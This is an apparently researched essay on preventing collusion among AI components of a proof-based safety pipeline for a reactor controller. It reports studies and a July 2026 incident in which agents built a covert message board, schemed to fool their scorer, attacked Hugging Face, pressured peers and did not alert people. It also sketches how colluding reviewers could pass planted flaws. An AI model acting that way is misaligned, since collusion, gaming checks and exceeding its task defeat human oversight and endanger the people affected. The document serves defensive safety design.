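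Giving each checker a veto increases false alarms. If each honest checker wrongly objects to 2% of good schedules, independently of the others, eight of them will block about 15%.

The game's weak point is that nobody knows what *G* is for an AI model, or whether a model's behaviour follows anything like these payoffs. Finding out requires observing what models do.

### The Colosseum audit

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for auditing teams of AI agents that are supposed to share a goal. The agents divide up software tickets, schedule patients and supplies across hospitals, or arrange meetings. They talk for several rounds, then each makes its choices. A formula gives the team's total reward, *F*, for every possible combination of choices.

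This setting allows an exact definition of collusion. Let *S* be a coalition of at least two agents, *x*\* the best combination of choices for the team, *x*_*S* what the coalition actually chooses, and *y* a baseline set of choices for everyone else. The coalition is Δ-collusive, for some Δ greater than zero, if

*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*_*S*, *y*) ≥ Δ.

A coalition is Δ-collusive if its choices reduce the team's earnings by at least Δ compared with *x*\*. Since the true optimum may be out of reach, Nakamura and colleagues take *x*\* to be what the team does in normal operation. If a team normally earns 100 but earns 85 with the coalition's choices, the coalition is Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 15.

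The main experiment replaces the team's loss with two other measures. The first is based on regret, the extra reward an agent could have had by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed fixed. Coalition advantage is the average regret outside the coalition minus the average regret inside. If outsiders each missed out on 4 points and members on 1, the advantage is 3. The second is a score from 0 to 5 that a language model, GPT-5.4, gives the agents' messages for how collusive they look. Three human annotators rated 36 of the transcripts, and the model agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual annotator did.

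Nakamura and colleagues give two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without changing their instructions or telling them or hinting that they should collude. They then compare the results with runs of the same problems without the channel, and call any shift towards the pair's own interests "unprompted collusion". In a second version, the prompt tells the pair to maximise their joint reward. The researchers tested nineteen models.

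| | Channel only | Channel and a prompt to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Models whose messages scored at least one point higher | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

The first figure, 11 of 19 models, could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract reports that most models showed a propensity to collude. Any gain above zero counts, however small. If the channel made no difference and each model's result were a coin toss, 11 or more of the 19 would show a gain about a third of the time. The probability of 15 or more is about 1%, so the prompted result is harder to attribute to chance.

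An appendix tests the effect of the private channel across nineteen models. The channel had no detectable effect on what the agents gained. It raised their average advantage by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. It did reliably change how they talked, raising the message score by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The models whose talk changed most did not gain most, and the correlation between the two measures was weak and slightly negative.

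Nakamura and colleagues retested one model, GPT-4.1 mini, with 50 runs instead of ten and found a significant advantage of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because its first-round result was high, and they call the finding exploratory. Some models may still collude in their actions even if others don't. Larger models tended to show less collusion than smaller ones.

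Even when the prompt asked for collusion, some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that did nothing for the coalition, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, did no better even when the colluders chose first, although better actions were available. Prompts that urged deception and manipulation also produced less advantage than a plain instruction to maximise the pair's reward. These failures look like a limit of skill, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

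The damage a coalition did also depended on its members' roles. In the hospital task, one agent controls the transfer of scarce supplies. When the prompt told coalitions to damage the team's result, those that included this agent raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for benign teams. Coalitions made up only of hospital departments raised it to between 0.07 and 0.20. The auxiliary checker has a similar role in a guaranteed-safe pipeline, since no coalition succeeds reliably without it.

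### Telling collusion from teamwork

Two colleagues who can talk privately will often do better than two who can't, and this need not be sinister. One message that Nakamura and colleagues print as an example of unprompted collusion would seem polite in an office. In it, an agent claims a task that suits it and proposes that the pair avoid duplicating each other's work.

Under the formal definition, a pair is Δ-collusive if its choices leave the team worse off, even by mistake. Coalition advantage is ambiguous for a different reason: a pair that avoids clashes will have less regret than agents that keep colliding, whether or not anyone meant to exclude them. The message score comes closest to measuring intention, but its average rise of half a point is small, and one of its three rubrics describes a score of 2 as mild coordination that could be normal cooperation.

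Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they infer collusion from behaviour and cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra capacity to communicate. A further control would help separate the two: the same two agents would get the same extra channel, but the whole team could read it. If the pair gained just as much, the gain would be due to the extra capacity to communicate.

Colosseum also does not vary what one agent expects of another, and the test for collusion in a pipeline depends on those expectations. Its results provide evidence about whether agents are willing to form pairs, but little evidence about whether they are willing to cover for a partner.

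### Pacts in games and markets

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave agents in two competitive games an explicit choice to use a secret channel to one other player, or secret strategic hints for the pair. They told the agents that the offer was unfair to everyone else and that they could refuse it without penalty. An agent that accepted picked a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner agreed.

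Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, as private and exclusive but without the word "unfair", Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. More recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also changed their answers when the wording changed.

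The instructions mattered for some models. Without the order to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. Raising ethical concerns in the offer lowered the larger models' acceptance to between 0% and 16%. These figures therefore reflect how the situation was described at least as much as any settled disposition, so a designer cannot treat one refusal as proof that a model would refuse the same thing worded differently.

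A few models that reliably refuse can still prevent a lot of collusion. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases. Claude turned down every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. In the joining game, if one component never joins, *q* is 0 for any collusion that needs it.

One of the games, Liar's Bar, resembles the auxiliary checker's job more closely than anything in Colosseum. Players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. The players who later colluded challenged 97.6% of the time before the secret channel opened and 30.7% afterwards. Their average score tripled, from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game, though they bluffed only slightly more often. About 74% of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. These were small, older models in a game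 that rewards deceit, so the rate is weak evidence about a pipeline. But the same mechanism is the danger in a pipeline, where a reviewer could hold back because it has agreed to.

Sellers in a market can manage something similar without any promise. Zeng and Rudzicz cite earlier experiments in which language models settled on collusive prices, divided up markets or coordinated in auctions. Repetition is the usual explanation for collusion without an agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round at a high price. One that undercuts the other earns 18 once, and then 6 a round after the other retaliates. If a seller values the next round at δ times the present one, keeping the price high pays when

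10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 6δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/3.

They communicate only through prices that both can see, which is why Drexler counts repeated, observable decisions among the conditions that help collusion. The reactor's pipeline issues a certificate every day, so its decisions repeat often. If the auxiliary checker starts each day from the same fixed state, with no record of earlier verdicts, it can't reward or punish the other components for what they did the day before. Some memory may still survive, because the world model carries over from day to day and the builder keeps updating it.

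### Agents that found one another

The games have rules and stated payoffs, but in July 2026 a large number of agents at OpenAI coordinated when no one had set up an experiment on coordination. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company reconstructing what happened and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

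OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved by the intended method. Some agents given these tasks discovered that they shared an internal service with other agents and began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, mostly about ways to fool the program that would score them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% joined it.

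About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. They assigned one another work and developed rules for holding or vetoing each other's plans. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. In their reasoning, they wrote about helping "peers" or the "collective". Others pressed reluctant agents to do the same.

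Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one that declined to take part and another that limited what it did. In three to six cases, an agent considered alerting people, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

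The joining game fits this fairly well. An agent with an impossible task expects to fail anyway, so *L* is close to zero. With no obvious way to report and no reward for doing so, *R* is close to zero too. The threshold (*R* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*) is then also close to zero, so even a small chance that the others will cooperate is enough to make joining worthwhile. The sacrifices partly fit too. Several agents that gave up their own runs believed they had already spoiled their chances. But some had large budgets left and hesitated before going ahead, which looks more like a disposition to help other agents than a calculation. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases, which may partly explain this.

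The incident also fits Drexler's list fairly well, except that large numbers did not help, probably because of his second condition. An agent that stayed away did not stop the others, so collusion never required every agent to take part. In one case an agent did have an effective veto. When another agent asked for the group's consent to email a dataset's owner, the first objected that this would be social engineering, and the email was not sent.

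An AI model that reviews another model's work may itself hold back. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### The distance to a proof pipeline

None of these agents built a world model, searched for a certificate or reviewed either one. Getting a planted omission through the pipeline requires three components to each do their part, and Colosseum's agents often failed to carry out much simpler plans. But the agents in the July incident kept up complicated joint projects for days, so lack of skill is a poor reason to expect that the models of late 2026 won't collude.

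The channels also differ. Nearly all the coordination in these studies took place in free conversation in ordinary language, and the experimenters created Colosseum's private channel. A designer can leave out such a channel, though OpenAI had also meant its agents to have none. The components of a pipeline still have to exchange world models and proofs, which are long documents.

Some features of a pipeline make it look more prone to collusion. Most of Colosseum's teams ran on a single model, as did most of the agents in the July incident, and the 2024 plan would start every component from one pretrained model. The July agents also had a common interest in getting past the same scorer. Rewarding a pipeline's components whenever a profitable schedule passes would give them a common interest too. The designer controls these rewards, and rewarding the auxiliary checker for the flaws it finds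 would at least remove the shared motive.

A closer experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could give an auxiliary checker a world model with an omission that they have shown it can recognise. In half the trials, they would tell the checker that the searcher is likely to exploit the omission and keep quiet about it, and in the other half that the searcher will report it. Everything else would stay the same, so any difference in how often the checker approves the model would come from what it expects of the searcher.

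Detecting a difference as small as that between approval rates of 1% and 2% would take about 2,300 reviews under each condition, by the usual statistical standards. Even if a checker approved none of 3,000 flawed models, its true approval rate could be as high as one in 1,000. That upper limit would apply only to the kinds of flaw and the wording that the experimenters tried.

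## Separation of duties among components

If testing cannot show that AI models will refuse to collude, a designer can still arrange the work so that no single model can approve an unsafe action alone. This is separation of duties, the rule that no one party may carry out every step of a transaction that could do harm. Businesses used it long before computers. For example, the clerk who orders a machine does not also sign for the delivery and pay the bill.

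### From safe-deposit boxes to AC-5

Security engineers use the term separation of privilege for a lock that needs two keys. The owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens the lock. Safe-deposit boxes use two keys, and some nuclear weapons fire only if two people give the correct command. In 1973 the computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out that computers could work the same way.

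David Clark and David Wilson built a model of commercial security around separation of duties in 1987. Military computer security was mainly about secrecy, but companies worry more about fraud and error, so the model's rules are meant to keep data correct. Staff may change the accounts only through approved programs, and the computer keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. One person authorises a purchase, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice, and a fourth pays. Someone who certifies a program may not run it. The accounts should then match the goods in the warehouse unless some of these people conspire.

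Static separation bars anyone who approves payments from ever requesting one, while dynamic separation lets the same person do both jobs, but never for the same payment. Dynamic separation suits a small office, but the computer has to record who did what on each payment. Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy from the commercial world that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's security criteria could not enforce on their own. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. Its policy was sensible and included separation of duty, yet it satisfied neither those criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

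NIST, the US standards agency, lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in its catalogue of security controls. The control requires an organisation to identify the duties that different individuals should hold and set access permissions to match. For example, staff who administer access controls should not also administer audits. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, includes AC-5 in its Class C and Class D baselines but not in Class B.

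NIST says the purpose of AC-5 is to help reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". Separation ensures that no single party can complete a harmful transaction, but two parties who collude may still be able to.

### Who may do what at the reactor

The matrix below applies the rule to the coolant schedule. A blank cell means no access.

| | World model | Specification | Formal statement | Schedule and certificate | Release |
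|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Writes | Reads | | | |
| Drafter | Reads | Writes | | | |
| Formaliser | Reads | Reads | Writes | | |
| Auxiliary checker | Reviews | Reviews | Reviews | | |
| Plant engineers | Approve | Approve | Approve | | Can stop |
| Proof searcher | Reads | Reads | Reads | Writes | |
| Proof checker | Reads | | Reads | Checks | |
| Release program | Compares | | Compares | Compares | Starts the schedule |

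The release program is short and contains no AI model. It computes a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It starts the schedule only if the proof checker used the same world model and formal statement that the engineers approved, and if the certificate belongs to this schedule.

Most ways of merging two AI roles can lead to a false guarantee. A builder that reviews its own world model can approve its own omission. A searcher that also writes the formal statement can weaken it until an unsafe schedule passes. A searcher that also reviews the world model can leave a gap unreported and exploit it the next day. A builder that also searches can exploit a gap in its own world model without communicating with another component.

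The matrix is only as reliable as the control over who can change it. An auditor therefore has to check whether the searcher can change its own permissions, or the rules on who may change them, as well as whether it can edit the world model. A pipeline in which an AI model assigns the jobs fails this test, because that model could assign itself any of them.

Requiring two approvals can delay the response to an emergency. NIST tells organisations to consider that risk where public or environmental safety may require an immediate response. At the reactor, the requirement should therefore apply to starting a schedule but not to stopping one. Any engineer should be able to hand the plant to the backup controller without asking anyone.

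Keeping an AI model from holding two roles for one action is also harder than it sounds. Suppose an AI model corrects the world model's description of the cooling pipes on Monday and reviews the world model on Tuesday. The jobs are on different days, but Tuesday's certificate depends on both. Dynamic separation therefore has to track which AI models have contributed to each file, so that none reviews a world model containing its own work. After a few months, every AI model in a small pool may have contributed something, leaving none eligible to review.

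Static separation avoids this by giving each model one permanent job, but then the same builder and reviewer are paired every day. NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual approval, to reduce the risk of collusion. The plant could combine separation with rotation by keeping a separate pool of models for each job and drawing a reviewer at random after the builder has submitted its work. If one reviewer in a pool of five is willing to collude, the builder has a 20% chance of drawing it. Resubmissions would raise that chance, so the builder must not be able to resubmit after an honest reviewer's report.

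### The smallest coalition

The benefit of separation depends on whether the builder leaves a narrow gap that only a colluding searcher would find or a wide one that an honest searcher would also find. The table shows how many AI models must collude in each case, again assuming that honest reviewers miss nothing and that the engineers notice only what reviewers report.

| Arrangement | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
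|---|---|---|
| One AI model builds, reviews and searches | 1 | 1 |
| One builds and reviews, another searches | 2 | 1 |
| One builds and searches, another reviews | 2 | 2 |
| Three models each do one job | 3 | 2 |
| The same, with a second reviewer that has a veto | 4 | 3 |

The side reaction missing from the reactor's world model is a wide gap, so the searcher can contribute to the failure without colluding. Full separation therefore raises the minimum number of components that must collude from one to two. Once a different AI model reviews the work, separating the searcher from the builder adds no further protection in this case. A second reviewer with a veto does, as does an engineer who checks the chemistry without relying on the reviewer's summary.

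The same counts apply to a loophole in the specification if the drafter is counted instead of the builder, and to a weakened formal statement if the formaliser is.

### What counts as a different party

An organisation can usually tell whether two accounts belong to two people, but it is harder to tell whether two AI components are different models. Drexler points out in *The Open Agency Model* that an open-agency architecture describes roles and relationships, and that one very capable kind of model could in principle fill all the roles. The reactor's matrix would look the same if every AI row listed a copy of one model.

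NIST defines independence for a narrower case, filters that inspect files passing between secure networks. Two filters are independent if they use different code and different supporting libraries, and run as separate processes. Copies of one AI model can run as separate processes, but they don't meet the rest of the definition because they share all their weights. It is less clear how the definition applies to two models that have different weights but share much of their training data.

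There is no official guidance yet on separating duties among AI agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) is a project to adapt its catalogue of security and privacy controls to AI, which US agencies have had to call "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026. In October 2026, the project's page still listed multi-agent systems as a proposed use case.

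To count the separate parties in a coalition, the designer can list each event that might corrupt a component, such as a bad training run or a dishonest employee, and all the roles that event would corrupt. The count is the smallest number of events that together would corrupt every role the coalition needs. The table applies this method to a builder and its reviewer.

| The reviewer is | One event could corrupt both | An event could corrupt only the builder |
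|---|---|---|
| A copy of the builder | A flaw in the shared weights | A misleading document that only the builder reads |
| Another fine-tuned version of the same pretrained model | A flaw from pretraining | A badly chosen reward in the builder's fine-tuning |
| A distillation of the builder, trained on its outputs | A bias that shows in those outputs | A flaw that a later update gives the builder |
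| A separately trained model from the same developer | An employee with access to both | A flaw in the builder's own training run |
| A model from another developer | False data in public sources that both learned from | A decision by the builder's developer |

Whether two copies of a model count as separate parties depends on the threat. A second copy is a poor defence against a disposition to collude that lies in the weights. But if a false chemistry paper misled the builder, a copy that never read the paper may well notice that something is wrong.

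Most of the risk usually comes from events that the components share, such as pretraining. Suppose pretraining has a 1% chance of leaving a model disposed to collude, and fine-tuning has a further 1% chance, independent for each component. Two separately fine-tuned versions of one model are then both disposed to collude with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01², or about 1.01%. If they are also pretrained separately, the probability is 0.0199 for each and about 0.04% for both. Dalrymple's 2024 plan, which uses one pretrained model for every component, resembles the 1.01% case. Dividing the work among more fine-tuned versions of that model would barely change the figure.

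Using several developers removes the most obvious shared events, but it adds companies whose staff could tamper with a model. Using several developers also helps only if the plant knows the models' histories. If one developer trained its model on another's outputs, the two models share an origin that the plant cannot tell from their names.

### Paying a supervisor not to take bribes

Once there are two different parties, a designer can try to give them opposing interests. Economists have studied how to do this with people since Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner employs a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence that the worker would like to hide, and the worker can pay the supervisor to keep it from the owner. To counter this, the owner makes reporting worth more to the supervisor than silence.

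Suppose a contractor saves £100,000 by leaving a relief valve off the reactor, and an inspector photographs the empty fitting. The contractor would pay up to £100,000 for silence. Bribes are awkward to pay and to spend, so suppose each pound is worth only 60p to the inspector. The largest bribe is then worth £60,000 to the inspector, and a slightly larger reward for documenting the fault would be worth more than any bribe the contractor would pay.

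Fining the contractor as well increases the reward needed to prevent collusion. With a fine of £50,000, the contractor would pay up to £150,000 to avoid a report, so the reward has to rise to £90,000. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found this effect in a model of shareholders, managers and auditors. In their model, harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer, and so raises the cost of preventing collusion. This makes the greatest possible deterrence undesirable, even when auditing costs nothing.

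A large reward also invites a different fraud, in which the contractor leaves the valve off on purpose so that the inspector can report it and share the reward. The inspector would have to pay the contractor about £83,300 to cover the £50,000 fine, because the contractor also values each secret pound at 60p. The inspector would still keep about £6,700 of the £90,000 reward. With a fine of £75,000, the reward has to be at least £105,000 and a staged fault costs the inspector £125,000, so neither fraud pays.

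In general, let *S* be the saving, *F* the fine, *w* the reward, and *k* the value to one party of a pound that the other gives up. Preventing both frauds requires

*k*(*S* + *F*) ≤ *w* ≤ *F*/*k*.

When *k* is 0.9, the fine has to be more than four times the saving. When *k* is 1, no reward to one party can prevent both frauds, however large the fine, because the reward would have to be at least *S* + *F* and at most *F*. A *k* of 1 describes two parties who value each other's gains as much as their own, as copies of one AI model might.

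A pair that may collude needs an outside auditor. Kofman and Lawarree distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are costly but never collude. They show that the best contract may involve sending in the external auditor at random. If cheating saves the pair *S*, and an audit catches them with probability *a* and costs them a joint penalty *P*, cheating stops paying when *aP* ≥ (1 − *a*)*S*. For a saving of £100,000 and a penalty of £400,000, auditing one job in five is enough.

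A one-in-five audit backed by a penalty is good value for shareholders, who can survive an occasional fraud. It suits a reactor less well, because a coalition that the penalty fails to deter has an 80% chance of getting its first unsafe schedule past the audit. An external review of every new world model would be safer, and it would cost less than it sounds if the model changes less often than the schedule. It is also a large assumption that external auditors never collude. An AI model from another company may be a good choice of auditor, but it might still collude.

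*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes supervisors who take a bribe to stop checking from the usual case, in which the supervisor checks and then misreports the result. At the reactor, engineers can catch a reviewer that has stopped checking by planting known omissions in test versions of the world model. A reviewer that still checks can report every planted omission and pass only the one that its partner has somehow marked, so a perfect score on these tests is weaker evidence against misreporting than against not checking.

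A reward for reporting faults also needs a standard of evidence, or the supervisor will invent faults. *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (1999) summarises Tirole's result for "hard" information, which a supervisor can hide but others can verify. When information is hard, the owner is better off with a supervisor despite the possibility of collusion, provided that bribes are costly to arrange. The inspector's photograph is hard information. A reviewer's statement that the chemistry looks doubtful is not, but a statement comes close if it names a reaction and a temperature at which a laboratory can measure the reaction's heat.

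Colluders also find it harder to agree on terms when each knows something the other does not, a problem Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied in a 1997 paper on collusion under asymmetric information. Suppose the contractor can make only one offer and does not know the inspector's price, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to £200,000. A deal would benefit both whenever the price is below £100,000, which is half the time, but the contractor's best offer is £50,000, which succeeds only a quarter of the time. If the inspector reports a refused offer and the contractor then pays a £50,000 fine, the contractor does better to make no offer, because any offer would lose money on average.

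AI models from different sources might also struggle to work out what each would accept in return for colluding, unless they can predict each other well. Copies of one model would know this from the start.

Adding a supervisor can make matters worse. *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure*, a study of companies, finds that internal controls create the possibility of collusion and can leave the owner and employees worse off overall when colluding is easy. At the reactor, engineers may stop reading the world model once an auxiliary checker does it for them. If the engineers alone would miss 10% of omissions and an honest checker misses 1%, replacing them with the checker increases the risk if the chance that it colludes is above about 9%.

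### Whether rewards mean anything to an AI model

These results assume that the supervisor wants the reward. An inspector can spend £60,000, but an AI model has no obvious use for money, and rewarding a model could mean several different things.

Unlike an offer, a reward during training adjusts the model's weights so that the rewarded behaviour becomes more common. The resulting model may report omissions whether or not anyone will reward it again. The inequality still helps because it shows which behaviour the training signal favours. If a developer trains a builder and a reviewer together and scores them on their combined reward, *k* is 1, and the signal must favour either hiding omissions or staging them. Scoring the two separately removes that problem, but it does not show how either model will behave in cases unlike those in training.

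An operator can also promise a finished model a reward in its instructions. Such words can change behaviour, as they did in Zeng and Rudzicz's games, but a message from another component might change the reviewer's behaviour just as easily. AI models also do not always pursue their own scores. Some of the agents in the July 2026 incident hurt their own chances in order to help others, and a bonus for reporting might not have changed what they did.

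The obvious penalty for a model caught colluding is to stop using it. In a discussion of Drexler's essay, one commenter compared the components to prisoners who are questioned separately and executed if caught lying. This threat would work only if models try to avoid replacement, which a safety engineer might not want to encourage. Replacement would still do some good if models were indifferent to it, because it would remove the colluders that people catch. Over many rounds, though, it would also favour colluders that are hard to catch.

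Bribery is also harder between AI models than between people, which helps the designer. One model cannot pay another in cash. It could promise to be lenient in return later, but a reviewer with no memory of earlier days could not claim the favor. Economic models of collusion often assume that the parties can somehow enforce their secret agreement. But copies of one AI model may not need enforcement, since they may already want the same thing.

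The economics applies more directly to the companies that supply the models, because they understand money and can lose a contract. If different developers provide the builder and the reviewer, the plant can pay the reviewer's developer for each omission that a laboratory confirms, and charge the builder's developer a penalty. The bounty is a reason to train a reviewer that reports omissions, and the penalty is a reason to train a builder that avoids them. The companies could still collude, or stage omissions to collect the bounty, but courts and auditors have long experience with fraud between firms. How far the developers can pass these incentives on to their models depends on how well their training works.

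## Proof checkers that need no trust in the proof searcher

Nobody knows how well rewards would keep an AI reviewer honest, but a pipeline with a sound proof checker does not need an honest proof searcher.

### From certificate to verdict

In the simplest proof systems, a certificate is a list of lines. Each line is either an axiom, which the system accepts without proof, or a consequence of earlier lines under one of a few fixed rules. One common rule allows the line "B" once "A" and "if A, then B" have both appeared. The proof checker goes through the lines in order and confirms that each is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. It accepts the certificate if every line passes and the last line is the statement the engineers asked about.

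If the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to other truths, then every line of such a certificate is true, including the last. Write Check(*s*, *c*) for the checker's verdict on a certificate *c* for a statement *s*. Soundness means that

for every *s* and every *c*, if Check(*s*, *c*) = accept, then *s* is true.

The searcher can influence the verdict only by choosing *c*, and the guarantee covers every *c*, including one chosen by a hostile AI model. Searching for longer does not help a hostile searcher, because a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement.

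A proof checker is unsound if it accepts even one proof of False, the logician's name for a statement that can never be true. Every other statement follows from False, so such a checker can be made to certify any schedule. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration that used the Lean proof assistant, calls this kind of flaw a soundness bug and describes them as rare but not unknown.

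Developers of proof assistants try to avoid soundness bugs by putting the checker in a small program called the kernel. A much larger body of software around the kernel helps people write proofs and fills in routine steps. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users do not have to trust this software, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof the software produces.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) cite a tiny kernel, a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath language that can handle essentially all of mainstream mathematics. They want powerful AI systems to submit safety proofs for their actions, and argue that people could validate those proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the systems that wrote them.

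### Programs from strangers

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1997 George Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, asked how the owner of a computer could safely run a stranger's program, even inside the operating system. A digital signature shows who wrote the program, but trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. Necula's solution was to require a proof from the stranger:

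1. The owner publishes a safety policy, which might state what memory a program may read.
2. The stranger sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's software works out from the program exactly what the proof has to show. For an instruction that reads from memory, that includes showing that the policy allows reading from that address.
4. A simple checker validates the proof, and the program can then run any number of times without further safety checks.

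The third step prevents the stranger from proving something easier than the policy requires. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, validation usually fails. Necula points out that if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

"Safe" here means only that the program obeys the policy. One of Necula's examples is a short program that adds the numbers in a list. Its proof shows that the program reads only permitted memory and returns a whole number if it finishes. The proof doesn't show that the sum is correct, so a program that always returned 7 could have passed the same check.

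### Certificates for a controller

A coolant controller that reacts to the plant needs a certificate that covers every situation the controller might face. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its target and keeps decreasing as the system runs.

Suppose the target is 385 K. Let *x* be the number of kelvins above the target and *y* the shortfall in coolant flow, in suitable units, and suppose the world model gives

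d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *y* and d*y*/d*t* = −*x* − *y*.

A coolant shortfall warms the vessel, and the controller increases the flow when the vessel is too hot. The searcher proposes *V* = *x*² + *y*² as the certificate. The checker can confirm with a line of calculus that *V* falls:

d*V*/d*t* = 2*x*(−*x* + *y*) + 2*y*(−*x* − *y*) = −2*x*² − 2*y*² = −2*V*.

If *V* starts at 25 or less, it stays at 25 or less, so *x* never exceeds 5 and the vessel never exceeds 390 K. The temperature alone would not work as a certificate because it can rise while *V* falls, as it does at first when the vessel starts on target with a shortfall of 5.

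There is no general method for finding Lyapunov functions for complicated systems. A searcher may use intuition, trial and error, or a neural network. Ammann hopes to use neural certificates, in which a trained network replaces a formula like *x*² + *y*².

A network's output is harder to check than a sum of two squares. The conditions have to hold in every state the reactor could reach, and testing a million states would leave the states between them unchecked. The checker must therefore be able to prove facts about whole regions of states at once.

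### Clever guesses inside a fixed algorithm

One such method, branch-and-bound, divides the possibilities into pieces, computes a guaranteed bound for each, and subdivides any piece whose bound is too weak.

For example, suppose the cooling pipes may be fouled by any fraction *f* from 0 to 1, and the world model predicts a peak temperature of 378 + 40*f* − 40*f*² kelvins. The algorithm has to show that the peak stays below 400 K. The true maximum is 388 K, at *f* = 0.5. For a piece of the range from *a* to *b*, a safe upper bound is 378 + 40*b* − 40*a*², which takes each term at its highest.

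| Range of fouling | Bound on the peak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 418 K | Too high, so divide |
| 0 to 0.5 | 398 K | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 408 K | Too high, so divide |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 398 K | Proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 395.5 K | Proved |

An AI model can choose where to cut. A first cut at 0.01 would be nearly useless because the larger piece would still have a bound of about 418 K. With dozens of uncertain quantities, good cuts may determine whether a proof takes minutes or never finishes. But no choice of cuts could prove the false claim that the peak stays below 385 K, because any piece containing 0.5 has a bound of at least 388 K.

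Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed this kind of narrow job for highly capable AI models in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The same division of work suits SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. To prove a schedule safe, the solver looks for a combination of events that would make it unsafe and shows that none exists. An AI model can suggest which case to try next. Some solvers also write a proof for a separate program to check, and Dalrymple lists two formats for such proofs among the certificates a pipeline could use.

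This works only if the AI model is limited to choosing among valid steps. The fixed program must compute every bound itself, keep track of every unproved piece, and treat running out of time as a failure. It must also round its bounds up, or a bound of 400.0001 K might become 400 K. If the AI model could exclude a piece from checking or supply a bound that the program didn't recompute, correctness would depend on the AI model.

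Even when these conditions hold, the AI model can withhold proofs of true statements. Suppose the world model omits the side reaction, so the dangerous schedule at 392 K has a valid certificate, as does a safe one at 388 K. A colluding searcher could report that it had found no proof for the safe schedule and submit only the dangerous one. Engineers could guard against this by asking a second searcher to try any schedule the first one abandons.

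### The rest of the trusted base

A proof checker is a program running on a computer, so its guarantee depends on more than the rules of logic. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including the axioms.

Lean's logic has three standard axioms. A user can add others, and a theorem that uses them is only as reliable as they are. A built-in command lists every axiom a theorem relies on, so a pipeline can reject any certificate that uses an unapproved one.

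The standard axioms might be flawed. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) analyses which properties of them a safety proof depends on. Many safety claims are Π₁ statements, meaning statements that every case in a possibly endless list passes a mechanical test, such as "the program never breaks this rule at any step". If such a claim were false, the program would break the rule at some particular step, and this could be proved from the axioms by calculation. If the claim could also be proved from the axioms, they would be inconsistent. A proven Π₁ statement is therefore true as long as the axioms are consistent, even if some of them are false.

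Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so some assumption always remains unproved. That assumption is probably the safest part of the trusted base, because mathematicians have used similar axioms for decades without finding a contradiction.

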